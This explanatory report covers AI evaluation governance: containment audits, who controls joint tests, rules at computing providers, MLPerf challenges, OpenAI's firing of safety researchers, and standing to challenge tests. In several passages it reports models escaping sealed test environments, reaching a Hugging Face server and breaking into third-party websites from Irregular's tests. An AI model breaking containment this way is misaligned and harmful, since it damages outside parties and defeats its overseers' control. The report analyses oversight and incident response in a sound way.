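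The auditor is much more likely to find a problem by checking the sample for the faulty setting than by checking it for harm. A connection left open by mistake affects every run in that environment, including those in which the model behaved well. If there are 200 such runs, a 2% sample will almost certainly include one. But the auditor can see the fault only if the record shows what the network actually allowed. SC Media wants operators to keep such a record for every run, along with the version of the environment and the safeguards in force. A statement in the contract that the environment is isolated would not help, because the auditor is checking whether that statement is true.

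Rerunning a test is a poor way to find this kind of fault. If the operator has since closed the connection, the model can't reach the outside world, so the rerun shows no problem whatever happened the first time. Restoring the old environment would bring back both the fault and the danger to outsiders. Even then, one rerun would be unlikely to show a harmful outcome that occurred once in 23,500 runs.

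Reruns are better suited to checking scores. Raza and colleagues propose that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions and flag any whose results fall outside the reported margin of error. The formula above does not apply here, because a submission is a whole set of results rather than a single run, and because the selection is not purely random. Each organization must have at least one submission rerun per cycle, and most of the other reruns go to submissions with scores close to a penalty threshold.

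This is a sensible use of limited effort, but the two requirements can conflict. If ten organizations submit five sets of results each, 2% of the total is one submission, but covering every organization takes ten. A 2% sample can cover every organization only if they average at least 50 submissions each per cycle. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning a sample reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation without eliminating it, and they have not yet validated the framework in practice.

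Checking the configuration before a run does more to prevent containment failures, because one check covers every run that uses the configuration and happens before anyone can be hurt. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and refuse to start the test if it connects. This check would probably have caught the open connection at Irregular.

It would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was open on purpose and the settings matched the rule. It also would not reveal unknown flaws. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through one in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. An operator therefore still needs to monitor the test as it runs and be able to stop it.

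### Who controls a joint test?

Only someone with control over the test environment can check it before a run or shut it down. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, studied who has this kind of control when several organizations contribute to an evaluation. Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from four things that they examine:

- Power is control over the evaluation and over the resources it needs.
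- Access means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, such as how long access lasts and whether they run the models themselves or only see the outputs.
- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting it is about. Kenyan researchers, for example, criticized OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases.
- Independence is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

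Power over an evaluation consists of design authority, the power to decide what it tests and how, and infrastructure authority, control of the computers, data, funding and model access. Adan and colleagues also distinguish two levels of design authority. An evaluator with content authority contributes tasks, data or translations. An evaluator with framework authority sets the rules for everyone, including what counts as harm and how to score it. In a hacking test, for example, one institute might write the scenario while another decides how many successes it takes to rate a model dangerous.

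Combining the two parts of power gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, sometimes with a share for the evaluator | Others | Kenya's institute in the exercise on agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or there is none | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda |
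| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU AI Office in the exercise on agents |

To see how common these are, Adan and colleagues searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

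Design authority alone gave no project more than partial independence. The Uhura team designed its own benchmark in six African languages but ran it through the model developers' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. It published independently, but the developers could have ended its access. Only two projects rated high. Sunbird AI used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors, and the South African SAfriSenti team used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. A small project can therefore get infrastructure authority fairly cheaply.

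Money and hardware were not always the obstacle. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card and used scans from hospitals in five African countries. Its African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain.

Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint testing exercises by government institutes to see whether the same split appears among richer participants. The exercises were a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and the exercise on agents in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three. Australia ran its own tests in the last two but led neither. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of the three, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

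Contributing tasks did not give Kenya control over the evaluation. In the exercise on languages, its staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Kenya had a larger role in the exercise on agents, for which it supplied ten new fraud and phishing tasks. France was the only other institute outside the leads to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya had more influence over what the models were tested on, but no documented power to choose the models, change the scoring or rerun the tasks.

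The division of work matters for the quality of the results. In the exercise on agents, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge model, and Kiswahili was among the weakest languages. Kenya's Kiswahili speakers were well placed to notice bad scoring but had no recorded authority to replace the judge. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but they recommend that each participant lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring.

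The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Some of the coding decisions are also difficult. They code Lelapa AI, a South African company that relied on free Microsoft credits, as having partial control of its infrastructure, but AfroBench, which relied on free credits from Google and OpenAI, as having none. Lelapa could fall back on venture funding, which may justify the difference, but another team could reasonably have coded the two alike.

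Leading an exercise does not guarantee lasting control either, because an institute can run every test in one exercise and lack the access it needs for the next. In the exercise on languages, Singapore tested two models whose weights anyone could download, but AISI's July 2026 evaluation used models that the developers could withhold.

The study relies on public documents, which leave large gaps. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so the roles of the other seven are unknown. Private contracts may contain rights that no publication mentions. The documents also cannot show whether an institute wanted a larger role. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialize in languages and analysis. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they negotiated their roles.

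## How do providers of shared computing power set and enforce safety rules?

Many researchers test AI models on a supercomputer or cloud service that belongs to someone else. The owner decides who gets an account, what they may run and when to cut off their access. It can therefore stop an evaluation that everyone else has approved, even though it doesn't normally design or score the test.

A university team might want to know whether a freely downloadable model can hack into a simulated company. If the team has no suitable computers, it might look for a public program that gives researchers computing time.

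### Getting time on a public machine

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is moving from a pilot to a permanent service. The National Science Foundation counts more than 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations center for NAIRR with a $35 million award over five years (SDSC, 2026). The pilot's call for proposals, described in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, includes safety research as a focus area, so the team's project would fit. The pilot requires everyone on a project to work through an eligible US-based organization, though most of its resources are open to people who aren't US citizens.

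Britain's program is also called the *AI Research Resource*. It offers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. The priority areas in its latest large call, which closed in July 2026, were fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, none of which obviously covers a hacking test.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a European body that gives researchers and companies access to public supercomputers. Its AI Factories combine AI-optimized machines with expert support. According to EuroHPC JU, one call is open only to industry. Its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to industry, universities, research institutes and public authorities, and has a stated focus on ethical AI.

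The table compares one route from each program. A GPU is the type of processor that runs most large AI models, and a GPU hour is one hour of use of one GPU.

| Route | Who may apply | Size and length | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | US-based researchers and educators, and some small firms with federal grants | Varies by resource; 12 months | Monthly review of proposals |
| UK open access call | UK-based researchers and AI developers, including companies | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours; 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants, then a decision by officials |
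| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small and medium-sized firms and startups | Up to 50,000 GPU hours; at most 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |

The British guidance, *AI open access call* (2026), makes ethical or responsible research one of four criteria for assessing proposals. Applicants review up to five of each other's proposals, so a materials scientist could judge the ethics of a hacking test. Officials from the government's science department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, make the final decision, partly by lottery among the strong proposals.

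Fast approval limits how much screening other programmes can do. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval in four working days. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*, a first-come, first-served route, allows at most two, with a check that covers eligibility and technical fit. Two days is enough to confirm that an applicant exists and that the software will run, but it would be a short time to decide whether a model might escape from its test. Safety therefore depends heavily on the rules that apply once a project has started.

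### What users may not do

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI forbid users to send malicious software, impersonate others, try to breach the system's security or use Isambard-AI commercially. So companies can apply for time on the system, but not for commercial use.

The Bulgarian supercomputer Discoverer, which takes projects allocated through EuroHPC, has stricter rules on hacking. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) forbids port scanning (probing a computer for ways in), malware and network attacks. It also forbids military applications and any work outside the approved proposal.

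The American position is harder to summarize because NAIRR pools machines from many owners, who may set their own conditions. NSF's older program, ACCESS, has detailed public rules. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations* shows that researchers can apply to use one of its machines through either program, with a separate application for each. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users may not seek financial gain, break the law or get around security controls, and the work must be open research intended for publication. These rules don't automatically apply to NAIRR projects.

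Most of these rules make sense for a human intruder or a student mining cryptocurrency, but they fit a hacking evaluation badly. A model that scans a simulated company's computers is port scanning, and the Bulgarian policy has no exception for simulated targets. Kolev gives a project's own agreement priority over the general policy, so the operator could probably approve a sealed exercise that way. Without an agreement, the team running the evaluation would depend on how staff interpreted the rule, so it would be wise to get written permission first.

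None of this commits the provider to containing the model. Bristol makes the user's institution responsible for everything done under its accounts and requires it to cover third-party claims arising from its use of the system. The university limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases. If a model on Isambard-AI broke into a third party's website, as models did from Irregular's environments, the university would expect the user's institution to pay any resulting claims.

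Discoverer's paying customers face somewhat different terms. They may keep their results confidential, but they must certify that their application is civilian, and the operator excludes anyone under relevant EU sanctions. The identity checks are the same as for academics. Each person has a named account, and staff must approve the cryptographic key they use to log in. Customers must also stay within fixed limits on computing and storage.

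The large American clouds are harder to compare, because many of the rules for big customers are in private contracts. The public terms of their research credits, which are free allowances of computing time, give only a partial view. Adan and colleagues found that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grants credits in 12-month cycles and that Microsoft's last as long as the individual credit agreement. In both cases, researchers have to reapply afterwards.

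### What a provider can see without reading the work

Providers keep extensive records of use. NAISS (2026), a Swedish host of EuroHPC computing, reserves the right to log all use of its services for security and to check that users follow the terms. ACCESS also uses logs for accounting, monitoring and security. Such records can show who logged in, which project's allocation they used, what hardware they used and for how long. Network logs can also show how much data left the machine and where it went, even if the contents are encrypted.

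The purpose of the work is much harder to infer. Suppose two teams each use 64 GPUs for 72 hours. Both load the same free model, ask it for 200,000 phishing emails and download about 400 megabytes of output. The first team has permission to measure how often the model refuses, and its graders need the emails to check the scoring. The second team plans to send the emails to real people from another computer.

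The two teams' billing records are identical. Reading their files might not help the provider tell them apart, since the emails could also be the same. The teams differ in what they do after the download, which the provider can't see. A project description may give staff a reason to trust the first team, but the second can copy it.

Network records are much better evidence of a containment failure. A provider that knew which runs were supposed to be sealed could raise an alarm at the first connection to an outside address, without opening any files. At UK AISI, general security monitoring of data transfers caught the July 2026 incident.

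Bristol already collects some of the necessary information. Users may exchange data only with locations that they listed in a due diligence assessment and that the university or UKRI approved. A connection to an unlisted location would therefore break the rules, and staff could detect it from traffic alone. The check would work less well for a team with permission to use the open internet, because harmful connections would be mixed with allowed ones.

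### Warning and suspension

If Bristol's staff see unexpected traffic from the team's hacking test, they can halt the program at once where necessary to protect the system, other users or the university's legitimate interests. They can also suspend the team's access if it "seems" to the university or UKRI that the team is breaking the terms, and discuss the matter with the project leader. The university doesn't have to warn the team first.

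The university needs stronger grounds to close an account permanently. It must reasonably determine that there was a material breach, that the use endangers the system or a third party, or that it could harm the system or another user's data. This two-stage arrangement is defensible for AI tests because a model can do damage within minutes. Waiting for proof before stopping it would be reckless, but the university can review the logs before deciding whether to end the project.

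Discoverer's policy includes graduated sanctions. On ACCESS, the organization that granted access, the owner of the machine and the project's leader can each suspend a user.

A team may also lose access without having done anything wrong. UKRI and the science department can pause any project on the British machines to make room for urgent national needs, giving as much notice as possible. A pause only delays most research, but if an evaluation is timed to a model's release, its results could arrive too late to inform the decision they were meant for.

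### Appealing a decision and challenging a rule

A team might object to the amount of computing time it received, the suspension of its account, or the rule it supposedly broke.

ACCESS has a formal appeal process, but it covers only decisions by the committee that reviews the largest requests. The project leader should file the appeal within four weeks, and can supply information that the reviewers asked for or argue that a reduced award was wrong or unfair. A rejected applicant can't appeal and has to submit a revised request in the next round, which may be six months away. The original reviewers consider the appeal where possible, so the process is better suited to correcting misunderstandings than bias.

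The British guidance describes no appeal after the officials' final decision. A refusal is less of a setback at NAIRR, which reviews proposals monthly, because a team can presumably improve its proposal and try again soon.

Discoverer's policy has a section on appeals for suspended users in its chapter on misuse and enforcement. Bristol promises to respond promptly to complaints. Users could also go to the English courts, but this would rarely be worthwhile, given the limit on the university's liability and the length of a typical project.

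None of these procedures would settle an objection to the rule itself. Suppose the team accepts that its model scanned ports but thinks the ban should exempt simulated targets. It could tell ACCESS or Bristol, but it would have no right to a decision. ACCESS takes comments through a feedback form and consults a user group and an outside advisory board, but NSF approves the policy. Bristol also accepts suggestions. It can change its terms whenever it reasonably and in good faith sees a need, and anyone who keeps using the system accepts the new version. Someone outside the program, such as the owner of a website that a model attacked, is in an even weaker position.

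### Should computing providers police AI?

A regulatory intermediary is an organization that checks other people's compliance on a regulator's behalf, as banks do when they screen customers for money laundering. Some researchers want computing providers to do this for AI. Adan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sastry and others as evidence that control over computing power gives leverage over how people use AI.

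Relying on computing providers to enforce safety rules is appealing because large AI workloads need specialized hardware that relatively few organizations own in quantity. Those organizations already know their customers and can stop a job. Without them, a regulator would have to find every dangerous project itself, which would be much harder.

The public programs have adopted narrower rules, which concern national security more than AI safety. In 2025, after new guidance from NSF, ACCESS barred people associated with organizations on several export-control and Defense Department lists and began closing the accounts of existing users who didn't qualify. Bristol requires compliance with British and American export controls. Its users must also help it supply any information about their work that it is required to give UKRI or the British authorities.

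The providers mostly leave compliance with AI law to their users. Bristol's users must follow the EU AI Act where it is relevant, but the university says it won't be responsible for ensuring that they do. Kolev also leaves risk management under the Act to the user.

ACCESS's changes also limit independent scrutiny, because retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated people can no longer lead or join a project. This excludes experienced auditors who work alone, although graduate students at US universities can still lead small projects.

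Wider duties would raise privacy problems. Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test questions secret, since a leaked question may end up in a model's training data, and a hacking test can contain details of real security flaws. A developer might also learn from administrative records that someone was testing its model, because NAISS may publish a user's name and organization along with the project's description and resource use.

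False alarms are probably a bigger problem than they first appear. Suppose two of 800 projects are secretly misusing the machines, and a monitoring system catches 90% of misuse but wrongly flags 2% of honest projects. On average it would flag about 16 honest projects and 1.8 dishonest ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. These numbers are invented, but honest projects will greatly outnumber dishonest ones on any research machine. The false alarms would also fall heavily on safety evaluators, because their work looks most like the misuse the system is meant to detect.

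Strict providers may also lose customers to lax ones. Someone with bad intentions can rent machines elsewhere, and a large developer can use its own, as OpenAI did for the tests that ended at Hugging Face. An academic team with one free allocation can't move as easily. Common rules would reduce this problem among providers within a government's jurisdiction, but they wouldn't cover providers abroad or a developer's own data center.

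These objections are strongest against a duty to judge what customers are working on. They are much weaker against duties to verify identity, watch for outside connections from runs the user has declared sealed, and notify people whose systems a model reached. A provider can do all three without reading the work, and each would have helped in at least one of the 2026 incidents or a similar one.

### Credits that a provider can withdraw

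A provider can influence an evaluation without suspending anyone. Suppose a small team uses free credits from an AI company to test that company's models, and finds that the newest one gives dangerous medical advice. The team can publish, but its credits run out in two months and the company will decide whether to renew them. The team might soften its wording, delay publication or pick a less sensitive topic next time, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

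The published terms do little to rule out a provider denying further access because of unwelcome findings. None of the programs that Adan and colleagues examined offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI requires outside researchers to reapply and decides at its discretion, and Anthropic requires a new application for each project. None of the commercial programs published its rules on what researchers may publish, so evaluators can't easily tell beforehand whether such a finding would count against them.

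Adan and colleagues present evidence that researchers depend on companies for credits, but they describe no case in which a company cut off credits because of a result. The projects they studied published their findings independently. However, self-censorship would be hard to detect in the public documents that were their main source. They cite a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that reliance on industry resources puts pressure on researchers even without explicit censorship.

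How much this matters depends on who supplies the credits. A developer that supplies credits for testing its own model has an obvious reason to care about the score, while a cloud company with no model in the test has little. The Uhura team tested OpenAI's models partly on OpenAI's credits, and several of its co-authors were OpenAI employees. This doesn't show that the results were biased, but OpenAI could have influenced the work through both its credits and its staff.

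Using several suppliers gives a project only limited protection. IrokoBench drew on Oracle, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and a research fund, so no single company could have ended the project. But developers still decide which services may offer their closed models, so computing credits from another supplier may not make up for losing access to a closed model. The team also had to make five separate applications. AfroBench took a more practical approach by releasing a smaller version of its benchmark that costs other researchers less to run.

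With public computing time, the developer doesn't decide whether an evaluator's access is renewed, at least for models that anyone can download, but projects still have deadlines. NAIRR projects end after 12 months, British projects after 6 or 12, and Fast Lane projects after at most 3. An evaluator following a model through several updates would have to win a new allocation whenever one expires, from officials who can also pause the work. A foundation grant may be better for a small team. The Hewlett Foundation, which paid for Sunbird AI's processor time, can fund work for several years and doesn't sell the models under test.

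## Who can challenge a rule, a test or a result?

Anyone can tell an operator that a test is unsafe or a score is wrong, but the operator often has no duty to reply. The recognized right to bring a challenge and have it decided is called standing. On shared testing platforms, standing usually comes from a contract or membership, which leaves out most of the people a test could harm.

| Challenger | What they can dispute | Who decides | Deadline | Possible remedy |
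|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Its own tests | The operator, or a court if there is a breach of contract | Depends on the contract | Repair, rerun or compensation |
| Rival developer | A competitor's result, if the platform has peer review | Other members | One week in MLPerf | Correction or withdrawal of the result |
| Employee | The employer's conduct | Managers, the board or, for some dangers, public authorities | Usually none for raising a concern | A change of practice; sometimes legal protection from retaliation |
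| Outside researcher | Anything, but only by persuasion | Nobody has to | None | Whatever the developer or operator offers |
| Harmed organization | Damage to its systems | A court | Two years for one important US claim | Compensation or a court order |
| Government | Whatever its laws cover | An agency, a legislature or a court | Depends on the law | Anything from a reply to a binding order |

Customers of a commercial operator can do little to challenge the tests it runs for their competitors, because they never see those tests. Rivals that aren't customers see even less.

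### How MLPerf lets competitors challenge each other

MLPerf, the MLCommons benchmark for computing speed, avoids this problem by showing every submission to the other submitters. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* restrict formal review to results from members and test partners. Others may run the benchmark but must disclose that their results are unverified.

The May 2024 version of MLCommons' submission rules includes a sample schedule that takes 26 days:

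1. Submission, day 0. Each company uploads its code, its logs and a description of its system. It must have registered at least eight weeks before.
2. Review, days 0 to 7. Submitters can read all the code and results, and each must review at least one other submission. MLCommons ranks companies by their number of results and pairs neighbors, so the largest submitters check each other.
3. Objection, by day 7. The objector must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Other companies can add their names. If every objector withdraws before the deadline, the objection closes.
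4. Decision, days 10 to 13. The accused company responds on day 10. The review committee makes the easy decisions the next day, asks for more information about the hard ones, and decides those by day 13.
5. Correction, by day 19. The company submits its final code or withdraws its results.
6. Publication, day 26.

Suppose company B finds that company A's program skips a step the rules require. If A admits the fault, it can start fixing it at once. Otherwise the committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", and if that fails, the submitters vote. If they support the objection but reject A's repair, they can ask A to withdraw or to move its entry to the open division, where programs don't have to match the reference version. The committee can also waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, provided A corrects it next time.

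When two submitters are in a dispute, both can vote on it. MLCommons accepts conflicts of interest on the committee and relies on competing interests to balance out. In a round with 24 submitters, like the one in April 2026, the other 22 would normally outvote the two in the dispute. Excluding a submission as deceptive requires the votes of two-thirds of the submitters, or 16 of the 24. Committee members who have not submitted anything break ties. If none of them can or will vote, the tie is broken by a random number generator.

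Competitors make good reviewers here because they understand the code, can read all of it and lose business if a rival cheats. They have much less reason to object to a fault they all share. If all 24 companies benefited from an unrealistic task, probably none would complain. Even if one did, its objection would have to cite a broken rule.

A company that thinks the task is wrong must raise this early with the working group that designs the benchmark. Planning starts about 28 weeks before submission. From 16 weeks before submission, the group may only fix bugs, and the code is final at four weeks. MLCommons wants these groups to seek opinions from people who don't submit results, usually through an advisory board that approves each new benchmark. Outsiders may therefore have some influence on the rules, but only if they are invited.

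MLPerf audits check whether the machine matches its description, which code review cannot do. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines*, the auditor compares the actual processors, memory and network cards with those listed in the company's file. The company must run the code it submitted and explain any discrepancy in writing. An operator of safety tests could adapt this audit quite easily by having someone compare the actual network settings with those the customer approved.

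Members can still object to a result after publication if the submission broke the rules and correcting it would cut performance by more than 5%. They object by emailing the chair of any working group, and the rules set no deadline. At least four chairs screen the objection and must give reasons if they reject it. Otherwise they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response.

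Outsiders have no standing at any of these stages. They can read the code once MLCommons publishes it, and if they find a fault they can try to persuade a member to object. But they can't find out whether a competitor already raised the same point and lost. The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, its decisions set no precedent, and MLCommons eventually deletes the private files from each round.

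MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades chat models on how they respond to hazardous prompts. The MLPerf rules apply only to the MLPerf benchmarks, so they don't give members or outsiders a right to contest an AILuminate grade. Peer review would also be harder for AILuminate because it keeps some of its prompts secret. A rival who suspected that a grade was too generous couldn't point to the misgraded answer. A reviewer with no model in the test could see the prompts more safely.

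### Employees and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can often see a fault long before outsiders can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from members of Congress about one such case. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives' answer was that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The employees had reached the right people, but nobody had to investigate their complaint or give them a reasoned decision.

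Employees also risk their jobs when they take a concern further. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. CNBC (2026) reported that he and Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

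The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On September 1, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, was also helping METR read the logs of the breach. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

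The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and that they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled:

- Korbak heard that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, he objected that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
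- Balesni heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He says that OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

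In an October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. In an earlier statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

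Both sides' accounts suggest that contact with outsiders contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The two sides dispute whether confidential information left the company, and whether OpenAI punished the researchers for a security breach or used one as a pretext. OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't settle either point. According to thezvi, most commentators outside OpenAI believed the researchers, but that judgment rests largely on the company's reputation. Wang's case is the hardest to understand, because the spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had no problem with the email access itself.

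The dismissals could discourage challenges even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all of them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. The three also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

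Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic took a first step in October in its agreement with METR, telling employees to share information with METR except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. A rule like this protects staff, who know beforehand what they may say, and the company, which can point to a specific breach.

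The law gives employees only partial protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law itself, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. These protections do not cover outside evaluators, and an open network connection in one test might not count as a catastrophic danger.

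### Flaw reports from outside researchers

A developer can't fire an outside researcher but may sue them. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for faults. Researchers who find a fault often don't know whom to tell. Some tell nobody, and others tell only one developer even though the same fault affects several.

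With 32 co-authors, they proposed a remedy in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three main parts:

- A standard flaw report identifies the system, the time, the fault, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the fault lies in a model's answers, the report should also estimate how often bad answers occur.
- A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules for testing. Developers would also accept anonymous reports and offer rewards for safety faults as well as security faults.
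- A disclosure coordination center would receive reports and pass them to everyone who needs to act, such as data providers and the developers of similar systems.

The center would be especially useful for a shared platform. In 2026, OpenAI and Google depended on Irregular to tell them about the fault in its own environment. A center could have warned all four developers directly if it had known who the customers were. The center would also need to keep some reports private until the operator had fixed the fault, because an attacker could use the details.

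The proposal is mainly about faults in AI systems, so parts of it would need to change to cover faults in a platform. For example, a report about an open network connection would need to describe the connection instead of estimating how often a model gives bad answers. The safe harbor is a bigger problem, because a developer's promise not to sue doesn't bind the company that owns the test environment. Irregular, or any other operator, would have to make its own promise.

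Since then, some leading developers have given more access to evaluators they choose. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, while OpenAI reported a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Such evaluators might notice a fault in a supplier's test environment if the developer holds the relevant records. But someone who finds the same fault without an invitation gets no safe harbor from these agreements and no right to a decision.

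### Harmed organizations and governments

The organizations that models reached through Irregular's tests were not parties to any agreement about those tests. They could complain to the companies involved, but they would generally have to go to court to get a binding decision.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorized access sue for compensation or a court order. They must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 and sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The discovery date matters because several victims in 2026 had not noticed the intrusion. Proving intent is a bigger obstacle, since a developer that believed its model was offline would deny intending any unauthorized access. A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, but the victim would have to show that the developer or operator owed it a duty of care.

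Such a lawsuit mostly deals with harm that has already happened. A business whose website recovered within an hour may have lost too little to sue, even though the next test could do much more damage.

A government can act before anyone is harmed, but its power depends on which part of the government is acting. On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13, Constantin reported. They wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place.

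OpenAI can refuse these requests, because a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. A committee with subpoena power can compel answers, and a regulator can order changes if a law allows it. Voluntary answers may also leave out important facts. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

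### A challenge to an open network connection

A hypothetical operator runs a three-day hacking test in what should be a sealed environment. On Monday morning, the owner of a small online shop notices repeated attempts to log in to her server and traces them to the operator's network. The table compares what happens if the operator's rules let anyone with evidence that a test contacted outside systems bring a challenge, and what may happen if they don't.

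| Time | The owner has standing | The owner has no standing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | She sends the times, the source address and an extract from her log | She sends the same email to a general inbox |
| 9:30 | A duty officer matches the address to a machine that is running the test | Nobody has to read the email |
| 9:40 | The officer stops the runs, blocks outgoing traffic and saves the logs | The test continues |
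| 12:00 | An engineer confirms that the environment can reach the internet; the halt continues and the operator warns the other members | The test continues |
| Thursday | A reviewer who did not set up the test is examining the evidence | The test is over, and the operator writes that it found no problem |
| The next Monday | The reviewer gives a decision with reasons | The owner has nobody to appeal to |

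In the first case, the reviewer would probably find that the rule was sound but the operator had broken it. The reviewer could order the operator to fix the problem, check the network before every run, search old records and notify anyone else the model had reached. The operator would also have to discard the scores from runs that used the connection. The owner could learn the outcome without seeing the confidential test.

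If the engineer finds no working connection, the operator can restart the test after about two hours. The reviewer would still look into the login attempts, because the engineer may have checked the wrong machine or someone may have closed the connection in the meantime.

A responsible operator might do all this for an owner who has no standing. UK AISI stopped its July 2026 test without anyone outside forcing it to. Standing matters when the operator is slow, doubts the complaint or would rather finish the test. Without it, the owner can still contact the police, a journalist or a lawyer, but none of them is likely to stop a test that ends on Thursday. She can't complain to the developer because she doesn't know whose model it was.

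The case is harder if the operator opened the connection deliberately, because it then followed its own rule. She would need the right to challenge the rule itself, since a procedure limited to rule breaches would reject her complaint, as MLPerf's would reject an objection that cited no rule.

### Would open standing let people obstruct tests?

Operators have good reason to worry about giving everyone the right to challenge. A company could complain to delay a competitor's release, and someone who opposes AI development could try to stop every test. Even a short delay can matter, since a one-day halt would have used up a quarter of the time SecureBio had to test Astra.

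The evidence needed to halt a test should depend on what happens if the operator waits. Let p be the probability that a complaint is correct, H the harm that a halt would then prevent, and C the cost of the halt. Stopping the test is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C. In an invented example, a three-hour halt costs $6,000 and an open connection would cause an average of $300,000 of harm in that time. The operator should then stop the test if there is more than a 2% chance that the complaint is correct. With a threshold this low, the shop owner's log should be enough for a halt, even if it wouldn't be enough for a final decision.

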